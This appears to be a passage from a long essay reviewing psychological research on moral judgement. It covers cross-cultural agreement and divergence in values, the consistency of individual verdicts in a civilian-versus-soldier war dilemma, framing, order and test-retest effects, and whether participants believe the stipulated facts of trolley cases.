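The same act can also seem better or worse depending on the relationship between the people involved. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked participants to imagine that a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson had wronged them. In one story, you do 80 per cent of a job you share with your parents, and they give you half of the pay. In the first study, 454 Chinese participants judged such acts most leniently when parents committed them (an average of 4.86 on a seven-point scale) and most harshly when a salesperson did (5.50).

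Ding and colleagues then compared how 301 Chinese and 273 American participants judged 24 other wrongs, such as interrupting an important meeting or failing to apologise for causing emotional harm. The Chinese participants judged wrongs by superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, but the Americans were harsher on wrongs by parents. A general Chinese tendency to give severe ratings could not explain this, since it would have made the Chinese ratings of parents more severe too. The result suggests that the two groups give different weight to who committed the wrong.

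This conclusion is tentative. The Americans averaged 44 years old and the Chinese 28, and people may well judge parents differently once they have children of their own. Ding and colleagues also report the same confidence interval (a range of plausible values for a difference) for a comparison on a seven-point scale and another on a 100-point scale. This looks like a mistake, so the effect sizes need checking.

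Distance seems to affect moral judgements more uniformly. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults in five small-scale and two large-scale societies tended to condemn a wrong less if it had happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. People in different places therefore tend to agree that a nearby theft is worse than a distant one, but they can still disagree about how bad a particular theft is. If two villages follow this pattern, each will be more upset by a theft at home than by the same theft in the other village.

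### Approval of cooperation in 60 societies

Agreement looks far more complete when researchers ask about general values. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested Curry's theory of morality as cooperation using ethnographies of 60 societies (detailed descriptions by researchers who have lived in them). Coders searched 3,460 paragraphs about morality for evidence that people approved or disapproved of the theory's seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, which range from helping kin to respecting property. Of the 962 pieces of evidence they found, 961 showed approval.

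The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. But seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk considered respect for property good.

This is strong evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit, though the record is incomplete. The researchers found approval of respecting property in 90 per cent of the societies, helping kin in 78 per cent, and dividing disputed goods in only 15 per cent. On average, they found evidence for between four and five of the seven values in each society. Most of the gaps probably reflect missing evidence rather than disagreement, because societies with longer records tended to show more of the values. A more serious worry is that the coders could count a mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as approval, which made positive findings easy to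 obtain.

The study shows that certain kinds of reason count in favour of an act almost everywhere. It does not show how much each kind counts, because the coders could record only whether approval was present. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently, as their theory predicts. Some societies put family before the group, and others put the group first. In some, people had an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while in others the wish to keep the group together overrode that duty.

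In a comment published with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asks what could refute the theory. The question is fair, because Curry and colleagues allow that people sometimes condemn cooperation that damages a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. Bloom also notes that people everywhere moralise sex and care about the treatment of the dead, neither of which is obviously connected to cooperation. His objection challenges the claim that cooperation explains all of morality, but it may only add to the things that people commonly value.

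### Which values conflict

Even a long list of common values shows little about how they fit together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed that people everywhere recognise ten broad values, which form a circle. In order, they are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition (which share a segment), benevolence, and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Benevolence means care for the people close to you, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature. Neighbouring values are compatible. Achievement and power, for instance, both involve getting ahead of others. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when a daughter wants to choose her own career but her parents expect her to take over the family shop.

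Schwartz tested this by asking people to rate the importance of many specific values. He then used a statistical method that maps values close together if people tend to rate them alike. If the people who care most about power tend to care least about equality, for example, those two values end up far apart. Curry and colleagues summarise his 1992 study, in which 40 samples of around 200 students and teachers each, from 20 countries, rated 56 values. Schwartz was testing eleven types of value at the time and later settled on ten.

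Schwartz found broadly the same map of values in most places, so people seem to experience the same values as conflicting. But tradition, conformity and benevolence were more important in communal societies, while self-direction, stimulation and universalism were more important in contractual ones, where people deal with each other more through agreements between individuals. So the daughter and her parents can agree that independence and obedience conflict, but disagree about which should take priority.

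Schwartz's model also includes values that few people would call moral, such as hedonism, and it does not directly show how people judge particular acts. Large surveys use few statements to measure people's priorities among these values. According to *Country's value priorities in health crisis*, the European Social Survey has used 21 statements to cover the full set, and the World Values Survey only 10 or 11.

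### Values that have moved apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' average answers to 27 of 40 survey questions tended to spread further apart between 1981 and 2022. They used the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to questions that the World Values Survey had asked every time, such as whether divorce is justifiable and whether obedience is an important quality in children. Some theorists of modernisation had expected trade, education and mass media to bring the priorities of different countries together.

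Differences between countries grew most on questions about individual freedom. Between the first and last waves of the survey, the spread increased by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience in children. Jackson and Medvedev give the example of Australia and Pakistan. When the survey first reached each country, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent surveys the figures were 18 and 49 per cent, so the gap had grown from 7 percentage points to 31 and reversed direction. Australians were already more accepting of divorce than Pakistanis, and that gap also widened. On a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), Australia's score rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's from 0.10 to 0.15.

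On these questions, averages in Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved towards greater tolerance of individual choice, while those in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Most of this divergence happened in the first five waves of the survey, and the spread levelled off in the last two. Countries in the same region also became more alike over the period.

These averages combine verdicts on practices with priorities among values, so we can't tell from them why the answers changed. Two Australians forty years apart might both care about children's welfare and personal freedom, but weigh them differently or hold different beliefs about what divorce does to children. A national average may also change because younger people have replaced older ones, even if no individual has changed their mind. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that all societies share one fixed set of priorities,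 and they give little support to the hope that contact between countries alone will produce one.

### Agreement about reasons

People who disagree on a moral question may still recognise each other's reasons. For example, a supporter of gay marriage may say that a ban is unfair, while an opponent may say that gay marriage breaks with tradition. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues tested whether both would agree that fairness is an argument for gay marriage and tradition an argument against it (*Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, 2021).

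Researchers gave 568 Americans a selection of 98 questions from a national survey, such as whether they favoured the death penalty for murder. After each answer, participants ticked the arguments that supported their view from a list covering eight concerns, including harm, fairness, liberty, authority and purity. They then ticked the arguments they would expect from someone on the other side. An argument's applicability score for an opinion is the proportion of people who tick it. If 70 per cent of liberals and 68 per cent of conservatives think that fairness supports an opinion, the two groups agree about the reason, even if they disagree about the opinion.

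Vartanova and colleagues measured how similar the groups' scores were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between liberals and conservatives was 0.93. Even two groups that agreed perfectly would have reached only about 0.94, because small samples contain noise. A study of 903 British participants gave similar results. The researchers also asked people in Israel and Brazil 27 of the questions. Agreement between any two of the four countries was between 0.85 and 0.92, while perfect agreement would have produced about 0.95 to 0.97.

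Agreement was weaker between people who took opposite sides on the question itself. In the United States, opponents scored 0.82, close to the 0.85 that perfect agreement would have produced. They scored 0.57 in Israel, where perfect agreement would have produced 0.69, and 0.53 in Brazil, where it would have produced 0.72. Opponents in Israel and Brazil still shared much of their understanding of the arguments, but their agreement was not near-perfect.

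This is agreement about which kinds of reason support an opinion, which is weaker than sharing values. An atheist can see that "God would approve" supports an opinion but give the argument no weight. Vartanova and colleagues conclude that people disagree about which justifications matter most. The participants also chose from a ready-made list, so they may have recognised arguments that would not have occurred to them. Cultural habits may show more clearly when people have to supply their own arguments. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, report that people in collectivist cultures appeal more often to convention, and people in individualist cultures more often to abstract principles.

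### Are the universals too abstract to matter?

Sceptics can object that values look universal only because researchers describe them vaguely. In an early version of this debate, John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is slighted or condemned by some whole society, while David Hume claimed in 1751 that people of all nations and ages had esteemed qualities such as courage, friendship and fidelity. Curry and colleagues conclude that Hume was right and Locke wrong, but both could be right, because Locke was thinking of rules that people live by and Hume of names for virtues.

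Property shows why the objection is serious. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that societies varied considerably in who could own things and in what they could own, which might be land, movable goods or other people. If they had coded these narrower categories, they acknowledge, they would have found each one in fewer societies. One society might punish people for stealing a neighbour's goat, and another might punish them for helping a neighbour's slave to escape. On the broad description, both respect property. Any two moral codes will agree if the description is broad enough, such as "people should behave properly".

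The best reply is that an abstract value has content if it limits what people will say about specific cases, and some of these values do. A society that admired cowardice and despised gratitude would have counted against Curry's theory, but he and his colleagues found none. Other shared judgements were about specific cases, as when Barrett's participants excused a man who hit someone to reach a bucket of water, and Awad's ranked three ways of stopping a boxcar.

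Vartanova's results are the most direct answer to the objection, because they connect broad concerns with specific issues. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed about where "fairness" applied, on questions as definite as whether the state should execute murderers. If the word were empty praise, people would have attached it to whatever opinion they held, and the two groups would have disagreed. The results come from four countries and online samples, so they cannot show that this holds everywhere, but they show that a broad moral concern can have a definite meaning for people who draw opposite conclusions from it.

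The reply is less convincing in the case of the slave. Respecting property means leaving other people's possessions alone, but that doesn't settle whether a person can be a possession. People who agree that stealing is wrong, and even that the slave's suffering is a reason to help him, may still disagree about whether that reason outweighs the owner's claim.

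## Are one person's moral judgements consistent and stable?

Two people who disagree about whether an owner's claim outweighs a slave's suffering may each be consistent in how they weigh such things. To test this, researchers ask the same person many related questions, or the same question more than once. People are very consistent when only the numbers in a dilemma change, but less so when the wording changes or when they are asked again a week later.

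### Trading civilians against soldiers

Trolley cases allow only two answers, so they can't show how someone balances one value against another. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) presents a war dilemma with intermediate options. Country A is certain to win a war that country B's rulers started against their civilians' wishes. If A attacks only the opposing army, it will spare nearly all civilians, but the war will drag on and millions of conscripts will die, about half from each side. If A bombs B's cities, it will kill civilians, but B will surrender quickly and the soldiers will be saved. A can also combine the two strategies.

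The researchers gave 1,745 American adults 21 versions of this dilemma. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, so bombing always reduced the total number of deaths. Six versions offered only the two extremes. The other 15 also offered compromises, such as killing 1 million civilians and letting 4 million of 6 million soldiers die. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right, and 71 per cent of them chose a compromise at least once.

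Everyone judged the 21 versions twice, once with this background story and once with a changed one. In the changed story, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

### A test for contradictions

Guzmán and colleagues checked whether people choose compromises haphazardly, using a test from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). When a person chooses an option, she reveals that she ranks it at least as high as the others on offer. She passes the test if these rankings never contradict each other, even when several are linked in a chain.

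We can write each outcome as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions. In one version, 6 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves two of them. Dora picks (2, 2), although (1, 4) is available. In another version, 5 million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves 1.25. Dora picks (1, 3.75), although (2, 2.5) is available.

- Her first choice implies that (2, 2) is at least as right as (1, 4). But (1, 4) is better than (1, 3.75), because it spares as many civilians and saves more soldiers. So (2, 2) must be better than (1, 3.75).
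- Her second choice implies that (1, 3.75) is at least as right as (2, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2). So (1, 3.75) must be better than (2, 2).

No single ranking could produce both choices if saving more lives is better, all else equal. Dora sacrificed more civilians in the version where each death achieved less. The supplement by Guzmán and colleagues shows that participants saw the options in the second version rounded to (1, 3) and (2, 2), but choosing (1, 3) there would produce the same contradiction.

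A person can commit up to 152 violations across 21 versions. The table compares participants' answers to the original story with those of several kinds of simulated participants.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |
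| Simulated: consistent extreme answers mixed with random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |
| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |

In the two changed stories, 77 and 78 per cent of participants passed the test without a violation. Someone who always picks the same extreme passes automatically, so the people who compromised are more informative. Most of them also passed, and they did better than simulated people who made a single slip. The simulation that copied answers from random participants reproduced the average response to each version but was full of contradictions, so individuals must have been following patterns of their own.

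### How consent changed the weights

Guzmán and colleagues also looked for a formula that would reproduce the average answers. In a slightly simplified form, the rightness of sparing *c* civilians and saving *s* soldiers is √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*), where α is the weight on civilians' lives and 1 − α the weight on soldiers' lives. Because of the square roots, each further life saved in one group adds less than the one before, so the best option usually saves some people from both groups.

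The weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group had chosen the war. It fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. If 6 million soldiers are at risk and A would have to kill 4 million civilians to save them all, the preferred choice under the formula is to spare about 2.0 million civilians in the original story, 1.6 million if the civilians supported the war, and 2.9 million if the soldiers volunteered. Someone who wanted only to minimise deaths would spare no civilians in any of these cases. Participants could therefore be consistent without following any standard moral theory.

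Most participants also responded to consent in a consistent direction. Sixty-nine per cent never spared more members of a group when that group had chosen the war than when it hadn't. Fewer than 1 per cent of simulated participants with the same average responses were this consistent.

### The dispute with dual-process theory

These results challenge one version of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. Greene holds that sacrificial dilemmas set automatic emotional responses against controlled reasoning about costs and benefits. On his account, the thought of pushing someone in Footbridge triggers an emotional response, while controlled reasoning favours saving the five. *Moral judgment as information processing* explains that the theory attributes judgements about rights and duties mainly to emotional responses, and judgements that favour the greater good to controlled reasoning.

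In 2012, Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the alarm produces an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other considerations. They called this idea speculative and said it should be tested. If it were right, people could not compromise between harming no civilians and saving the most lives. Their verdicts would depend on which process prevailed each time, and might not fit any single ranking. But most participants in the war experiment did compromise, and those who did so compromised in 58 per cent of the versions that allowed it, far too often for careless clicking to explain.

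Greene objected in a published letter, stating in its title that his theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), he also argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives, such as the number of lives at stake, and cited his earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional aversion with estimates of benefit. Cosmides and colleagues, who include the team that ran the war experiment, reply that he missed their main point. They wanted an explanation of why people's compromises respect GARP, and merely responding to incentives would produce many violations. The work Greene cited concerned how acceptable people find extreme options and does not specify how anyone would choose the best compromise.

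The reply is partly convincing. The idea of an alarm that nothing can outweigh fits the data badly, and saying that the mind "integrates" two responses doesn't explain why its answers are consistent. But a defender of Greene could add a weighing step that takes the emotional response as one of its inputs. Kahane (2012) also points out in *On the Wrong Track* that the theory makes two separate claims, one about the source of duty-based judgements and one about the source of utilitarian ones, so evidence against one claim need not count against the other.

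Many cognitive scientists have rejected the wider theory on empirical grounds, as Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*. Greene himself accepts in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that it needs revision, but maintains that studies of people with brain damage still support two distinct processes. Even if there are two processes, people seem able to strike a balance between what each favours.

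### Limits of the war experiment

Guzmán and colleagues infer that an unconscious system calculates which option is most right. They argue that nobody could stay consistent by conscious reasoning, because that would mean keeping track of up to 435 comparisons, and that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP. The second claim is too strong, because someone could respect GARP in all 21 versions without weighing anything, by always picking the middle option or, when there are two, the one that spares more civilians. This rule cannot explain the average answers, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but it could explain some individuals' perfect scores.

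The experiment also tested consistency only within a single dilemma. Guzmán and colleagues illustrate their theory with a forager who wonders how many fish he may steal from a neighbour to feed his sick brother, but they do not test whether people who protect civilians in the war would also protect the neighbour's fish, or refuse to push a man off a bridge. A person could pass GARP in each dilemma without any values that explain her judgements in all of them. Consistency is also harder to find in some other areas, since widely held judgements about very different populations seem to contradict one another.

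The researchers propose that the mind builds a ranking for the situation at hand and that this ranking then fades from memory. Their evidence is that most participants answered consistently within each story but changed their answers when the story about consent changed.

People's underlying values could still be stable. Someone might always believe that those who choose a war should bear more of its harm. They would then weigh civilians differently in the three stories, just as a fixed tax law produces different bills for people with different incomes. The results are compatible with a lasting rule of this kind but do not establish one, because the whole session lasted about 15 minutes.

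The results also don't show that people share the same weights. Guzmán and colleagues think that everyone has the same trade-off system but that experience calibrates it, so two people may judge the same case differently. Some participants always spared every civilian, others always saved every soldier, and most fell in between. The weight of 0.61 is for a hypothetical average person and may describe few real people.

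### The same facts in different words

In the war experiment, participants always saw the outcomes as numbers of deaths. Framing experiments vary how outcomes are described. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 per cent preferred the certain option. When the researchers described the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme, only 22 per cent preferred it.

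Wording also affects how people answer sacrificial dilemmas. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) note in *Moral judgment reloaded* that people lean towards inaction when a question uses the word "kill" and towards action when it emphasises "save". They therefore removed both words from the questions in their own set of dilemmas.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive with negative descriptions. When different people saw each description, the average effect was medium-sized, at 0.50 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw one description would be at about the 69th percentile of those who saw the other. But journals tend to publish striking results, and small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. Correcting for this lowered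 the estimate to 0.22, or about the 59th percentile.

The smaller figure is the better guide, although the correction involves guesswork about studies that nobody has seen. Most of the evidence also comes from the disease problem, which, in its original or a modified form, produced 207 of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario. Before the correction, the average effect was 0.55 for the original disease problem and 0.46 for other scenarios, so framing effects are not confined to the original wording. But we know much less about how framing affects judgements on promises, loyalty or fairness.

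Some critics doubt that the two descriptions state the same facts. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will survive. In a 2001 experiment described in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, James Druckman told people that 200 would be saved *and* 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. This suggests that people may be more consistent when they are told both outcomes. It doesn't make their original judgements consistent, unless the shorter descriptions led them to believe different things.

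Even the language of a dilemma can affect how people judge it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined data from 9,672 people and found that they gave somewhat more utilitarian answers in a foreign language than in their native one. The effect averaged 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.32 in dilemmas about direct personal harm, such as Footbridge. There was no reliable effect in impersonal dilemmas as a whole.

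### How many people change their minds?

The average difference between two groups given different wordings doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer if the wording changed. According to McDonald and colleagues, Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that framing leaves about 80 per cent of the intuitions in such studies unchanged. They object that this calculation hides differences between people. Suppose 60 per cent approve of an act under one wording and 40 per cent under another. The difference is 20 points, but anywhere between 20 and 100 per cent of people might answer the two wordings differently, because some could switch in each direction.

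Researchers can avoid this problem by showing both wordings to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this with four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence from framing. However, participants may notice the second wording and try to match their earlier answer.

Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people's verdicts are fairly stable, we should consider how framing affects the *strength* of their intuitions. For example, a person might oppose an act under two descriptions but find it monstrous under one and only doubtful under the other. Strength matters for reflective equilibrium because people whose principles and judgements conflict usually keep whichever they feel surer about.

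### Order effects, even among philosophers

The order in which people see cases can also change their answers. People who see Footbridge first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who see Switch first. Seeing Switch first usually does much less to make Footbridge seem acceptable. Order has little effect on judgements that almost everyone holds firmly, and more on cases that people find difficult. The order of facts within a single story can matter too. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* tested this with information about what someone intended and what harm he caused, and reports that the information presented last had more influence (a recency effect).

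Trained philosophers are also influenced by the order in which they read moral cases. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields and 1,389 people outside academia, and found order effects of similar size in all three groups. The order of the cases even influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so studying principles had not given them a stable basis for correcting their verdicts.

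In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effects of framing or order. Philosophers who reported expertise or a stable opinion on the issue did no better than the others. These experiments covered only a few kinds of scenario, and a short pause is not the same as years of work on a problem. Still, the results make it hard to dismiss framing effects as mistakes by careless or untrained people. Status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, raises a similar worry about judgements of which life is best.

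### The same question a week later

People can also give different answers to the same question at different times. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and then again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make participants less likely to recognise the stories.

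On average, 49 per cent of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching between thinking that someone should sacrifice one person and thinking that they should not. Just over half reversed at least one of their six judgements. Twenty per cent reversed their view of a case in which someone can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers to a room with one, compared with 8 per cent for a case in which a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs. The gas case closely resembles Switch, so many people may waver about a sacrifice that most accept in surveys.

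These answers were far from random, since coin tosses would have produced reversals in about half of cases. The correlation between ratings in the two sessions was 0.66 on average. If each rating combines a fixed attitude with some passing influence, about two-thirds of the variation between people's ratings reflects their lasting attitudes. In 2017, Erik Helzer and colleagues reported the same correlation from a study in which people judged five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart, and described the judgements as highly consistent. However, they compared each person's average answer across the dilemmas, and averaging should cancel out some of the passing influences. Their figure is therefore weaker evidence of consistency than the same figure for single dilemmas.

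Reversals would not be worrying if they came from further thought. To check whether they did, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested 241 of the participants a third time. Only 16 per cent reported that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Participants who had reversed a judgement between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third, whereas we would expect a considered change of mind to last longer. People do not always know why their opinions changed, but reflection probably explains only a minority of these reversals.

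Some of the changes may come from small shifts in how strict people feel. Ann rejected Footbridge because its score of 5 was above her limit of 4. If a lenient mood raised her limit to 5.5, she would accept it, even though her weights and her ranking of the cases had not changed. This explanation works best for people who were nearly undecided, but many were not. When participants reversed a judgement, their rating moved by 3.56 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. Some participants may have answered carelessly, in which case people's real-life judgements could be more stable.

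General statements of value were not clearly more stable than judgements of particular dilemmas in two studies that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite. Both studies repeated a questionnaire about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.82 in one and between 0.46 and 0.75 in the other. The comparison with the dilemmas is rough because the studies used different scales and intervals. Still, it gives little support to the idea that fixed values lie beneath people's changeable verdicts, since the general statements should then be much more stable.

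### How people can be both consistent and changeable

The war experiment and the framing experiments conflict less than they seem. Suppose the wording of a story influences how much weight Dora gives to civilians, and she then applies this weight to every version she sees. She gives them a weight of 0.7 when she reads about civilians killed and 0.5 when she reads about civilians spared. With 6 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at risk, the formula from the war experiment has her spare about 2.4 million civilians after the first wording and 1.6 million after the second. She could pass GARP perfectly in each session even though her answers in one would contradict her answers in the other.

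Trying to be consistent can even produce an order effect. A person who has refused to push a man off a bridge may notice that Switch also involves one life against five, and refuse to flip the switch as well. Her two answers are consistent, but she would have agreed to flip the switch if she had seen that case first.

Someone with one lasting ranking of values could give civilians less weight because they supported a war, since consent is plausibly a reason to do so. But they would not give civilians less weight because a sentence contains the word "spared", unless they thought the word itself mattered. Most people would probably reject that reason if someone pointed it out, but they would still need another way to decide which of their two answers to keep.

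It would help to repeat the war experiment with the same people several weeks apart, describing the outcomes as deaths in one session and as lives saved in the other. If each person's weights stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that lasting values produce the temporary rankings. If people were consistent within each session but their weights changed from one to the next, we would have to conclude that they can apply values coherently without having settled how much those values matter.

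## Do people judge the hypothetical scenario they are given?

An experiment can measure how much weight people give to a value only if they judge the case the researcher describes, and often they seem to judge a different one. Suppose Eric reads Footbridge and says he would not push. At least six reasons could lead him to refuse, so we can't conclude from his answer alone that he thinks it wrong to kill one person in that way to save five. For each reason, we would expect a different change to the story to change his answer.

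| Why Eric refuses | A change that should alter his answer |
|---|---|
| He values something that the push would violate, such as the person's right not to be used | The large person agrees to die for the five |
| He doubts that a body would stop a boxcar | The fall will trip an automatic brake that Eric has seen working |
| He has a bias towards leaving things as they are | The large person is already falling, and Eric can only prevent the fall |
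| He follows a rule against killing because people who make exceptions are often mistaken | The decision belongs to someone who cannot be mistaken and whom nobody will imitate |
| He wants to look trustworthy | He answers anonymously, or to people who would admire him for pushing |
| He declines to play because the story strikes him as silly or offensive | The choice is real, or a more believable story poses the same conflict |

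Some of these changes fit more than one explanation. If the large person is already falling, Eric might let the person fall because he prefers the status quo, or because he thinks killing is worse than letting die. A case in which acting harms nobody would help distinguish the two. If the side track is empty and Eric still won't flip the switch, his reason cannot be an objection to killing.

Someone who refuses to push because of a protective rule can seem to doubt that pushing would work. They may accept that it would work this time, but believe that people who kill whenever it seems best do more harm in the long run. Eric could have several of these reasons at once, and he may not know which led to his verdict. Psychologists call it moral dumbfounding when people stick to a verdict but cannot give a reason for it.

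Agreeing to push is no easier to interpret, because a person may be treating the story as an arithmetic problem and answering only that five is more than one.

### How much doubt would justify refusing?

The most direct research is on whether people doubt the stated facts. In seven studies with 968 participants, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found that people replaced the outcomes in a scenario with their own estimates of what would happen, even when they were told explicitly that an action would have a particular result. These estimates then influenced their moral judgements.

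We can work out how much doubt would justify refusing to push in Footbridge. Suppose the push is certain to kill the large person, and the body stops the boxcar with probability *p*. Without the push, the five die with probability *q*, since they might hear the boxcar and jump clear.

- If Eric does nothing, the expected number of deaths is 5*q*.
- If he pushes, it is 1 + 5*q*(1 − *p*), because the five remain in danger whenever the body fails to stop the boxcar.

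Pushing therefore lowers the expected number of deaths only if 5*pq* is greater than 1. With the stipulated values of *p* = *q* = 1, pushing saves four lives. But if Eric thinks both probabilities are 0.4, 5*pq* is 0.8. He should expect 2.2 deaths if he pushes and 2 if he does not, so he could refuse simply because he wants fewer people to die.

Mild doubt is not enough to justify refusing to push. If Eric thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the five will otherwise die and a 0.7 probability that the body will stop the boxcar, pushing still saves a net of about one and a half lives on average. If he is certain that the five will otherwise die, doubt justifies refusing only if he thinks the body has less than a one in five chance of stopping the boxcar.

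The same doubt would affect the other trolley cases differently. In Switch, the five are safe once the boxcar is on the side track, so flipping the switch lowers expected deaths whenever 5*q* is greater than 1. Loop, like Footbridge, relies on a body to stop the boxcar, so 5*pq* must be greater than 1. If both probabilities are 0.4, 5*q* is 2 and 5*pq* is 0.8, so Eric would accept Switch but refuse Loop and Footbridge, even if he saw nothing wrong with using a person as a means.

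Awad and colleagues found the same order in 42 countries, but if people everywhere doubt that a body can stop a boxcar, part of that agreement may come from shared beliefs about physics rather than shared values. Ryazanov and colleagues raise the same worry about intention, which may affect moral judgements partly by changing how likely people think an outcome is. But doubt about the body would not explain why people find Footbridge worse than Loop, unless they also think a push is more likely to go wrong than a switch.

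### What participants think will happen

Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, asked people to estimate the probability of each outcome in two such stories. In one, a truck driver can either hit a car and send the five people inside over a cliff, or swerve into a bystander. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person off a cliff. In the first study, with 112 participants, 82 per cent thought it morally better to kill the one person in the car story, but only 47 per cent thought so in the hostage story.

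The 401 participants in the second study were told exactly who would die and who would not, but they still did not believe it. The table gives the average estimates implied by Shou and Song's statistical model and the expected number of survivors calculated from those estimates.

| | Car story | Hostage story |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if the participant kills the one | 74% | 40% |
| The one dies if the participant kills him | 80% | 86% |
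| The five die if the participant does nothing | 74% | 68% |
| The one survives if the participant does nothing | 62% | 40% |
| Expected survivors after killing | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected survivors after doing nothing | 1.9 | 2.0 |

People had good reason to doubt that killing one person would save the hostages, since a gangster who makes such a threat may not keep his word. On these averages, killing the one person saves about two lives in the car story and almost none in the hostage story. Between 70 and 77 per cent chose to kill in the car story and between 39 and 43 per cent in the hostage story, which is roughly what we would expect if many of them wanted to minimise deaths.

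Shou and Song nevertheless conclude that doubt cannot fully explain refusals, because almost all participants' estimates favoured killing, including those of people who refused. The conclusion may be right, but their evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The formula printed in the paper is supposed to count survivors, but when it scores doing nothing, it subtracts the chance that the five survive without any killing instead of adding it. If Shou and Song used this formula, they made killing look much better than it was by the participants' own estimates. The averages in the table cover all participants, so they don't show how many refusers expected killing to save lives.

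Alternatively, people may first decide that an act is wrong and then justify themselves by calling it unlikely to work. Shou and Song tested this by asking some participants for their estimates before they chose, and by giving others a third option in which nobody died, such as stalling the gangster until the police arrived. About nine in ten of the second group took the third option, so they had no refusal to justify, yet their estimates were much the same as everyone else's. This makes simple self-justification unlikely, but people may still have disliked the idea of pushing someone as soon as they read it, and this may have affected their estimates.

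Doubt can also lead to a refusal by making a rule more attractive. According to a *Nautilus* article about research by Kortenkamp and Moore, people who are unsure of an act's outcome may feel safer following a moral precept. If so, telling Eric that the push *might* save the five should make him think less about outcomes in general, by more than the lower odds alone would justify.

### Does saving more people change the answer?

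One way to test the first reading in the table is to raise the number of lives at stake and see whether people stop objecting. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a man called Harry can save people from a terrorist attack only if bystanders die. Most participants were confident that Harry should not kill 99 people to save 100. They were about evenly split on whether he should kill one to save two, and most were confident that he should kill one to save 100.

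Nelkin and colleagues take this as support for threshold deontology, the view that people's rights normally forbid killing them, but a large enough benefit can override those rights. Someone with this view might refuse to kill one person to save two but agree to kill one to save five. A yes-or-no question about a single ratio would not reveal this threshold, and could make her look like a strict utilitarian or a strict defender of rights, depending on the ratio.

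The ratio of deaths to lives saved seemed to matter more than the difference between them. Participants gave almost the same answers when Harry could kill one to save two, 10 to save 20, or 100 to save 200, although the net gain rose from one life to 100.

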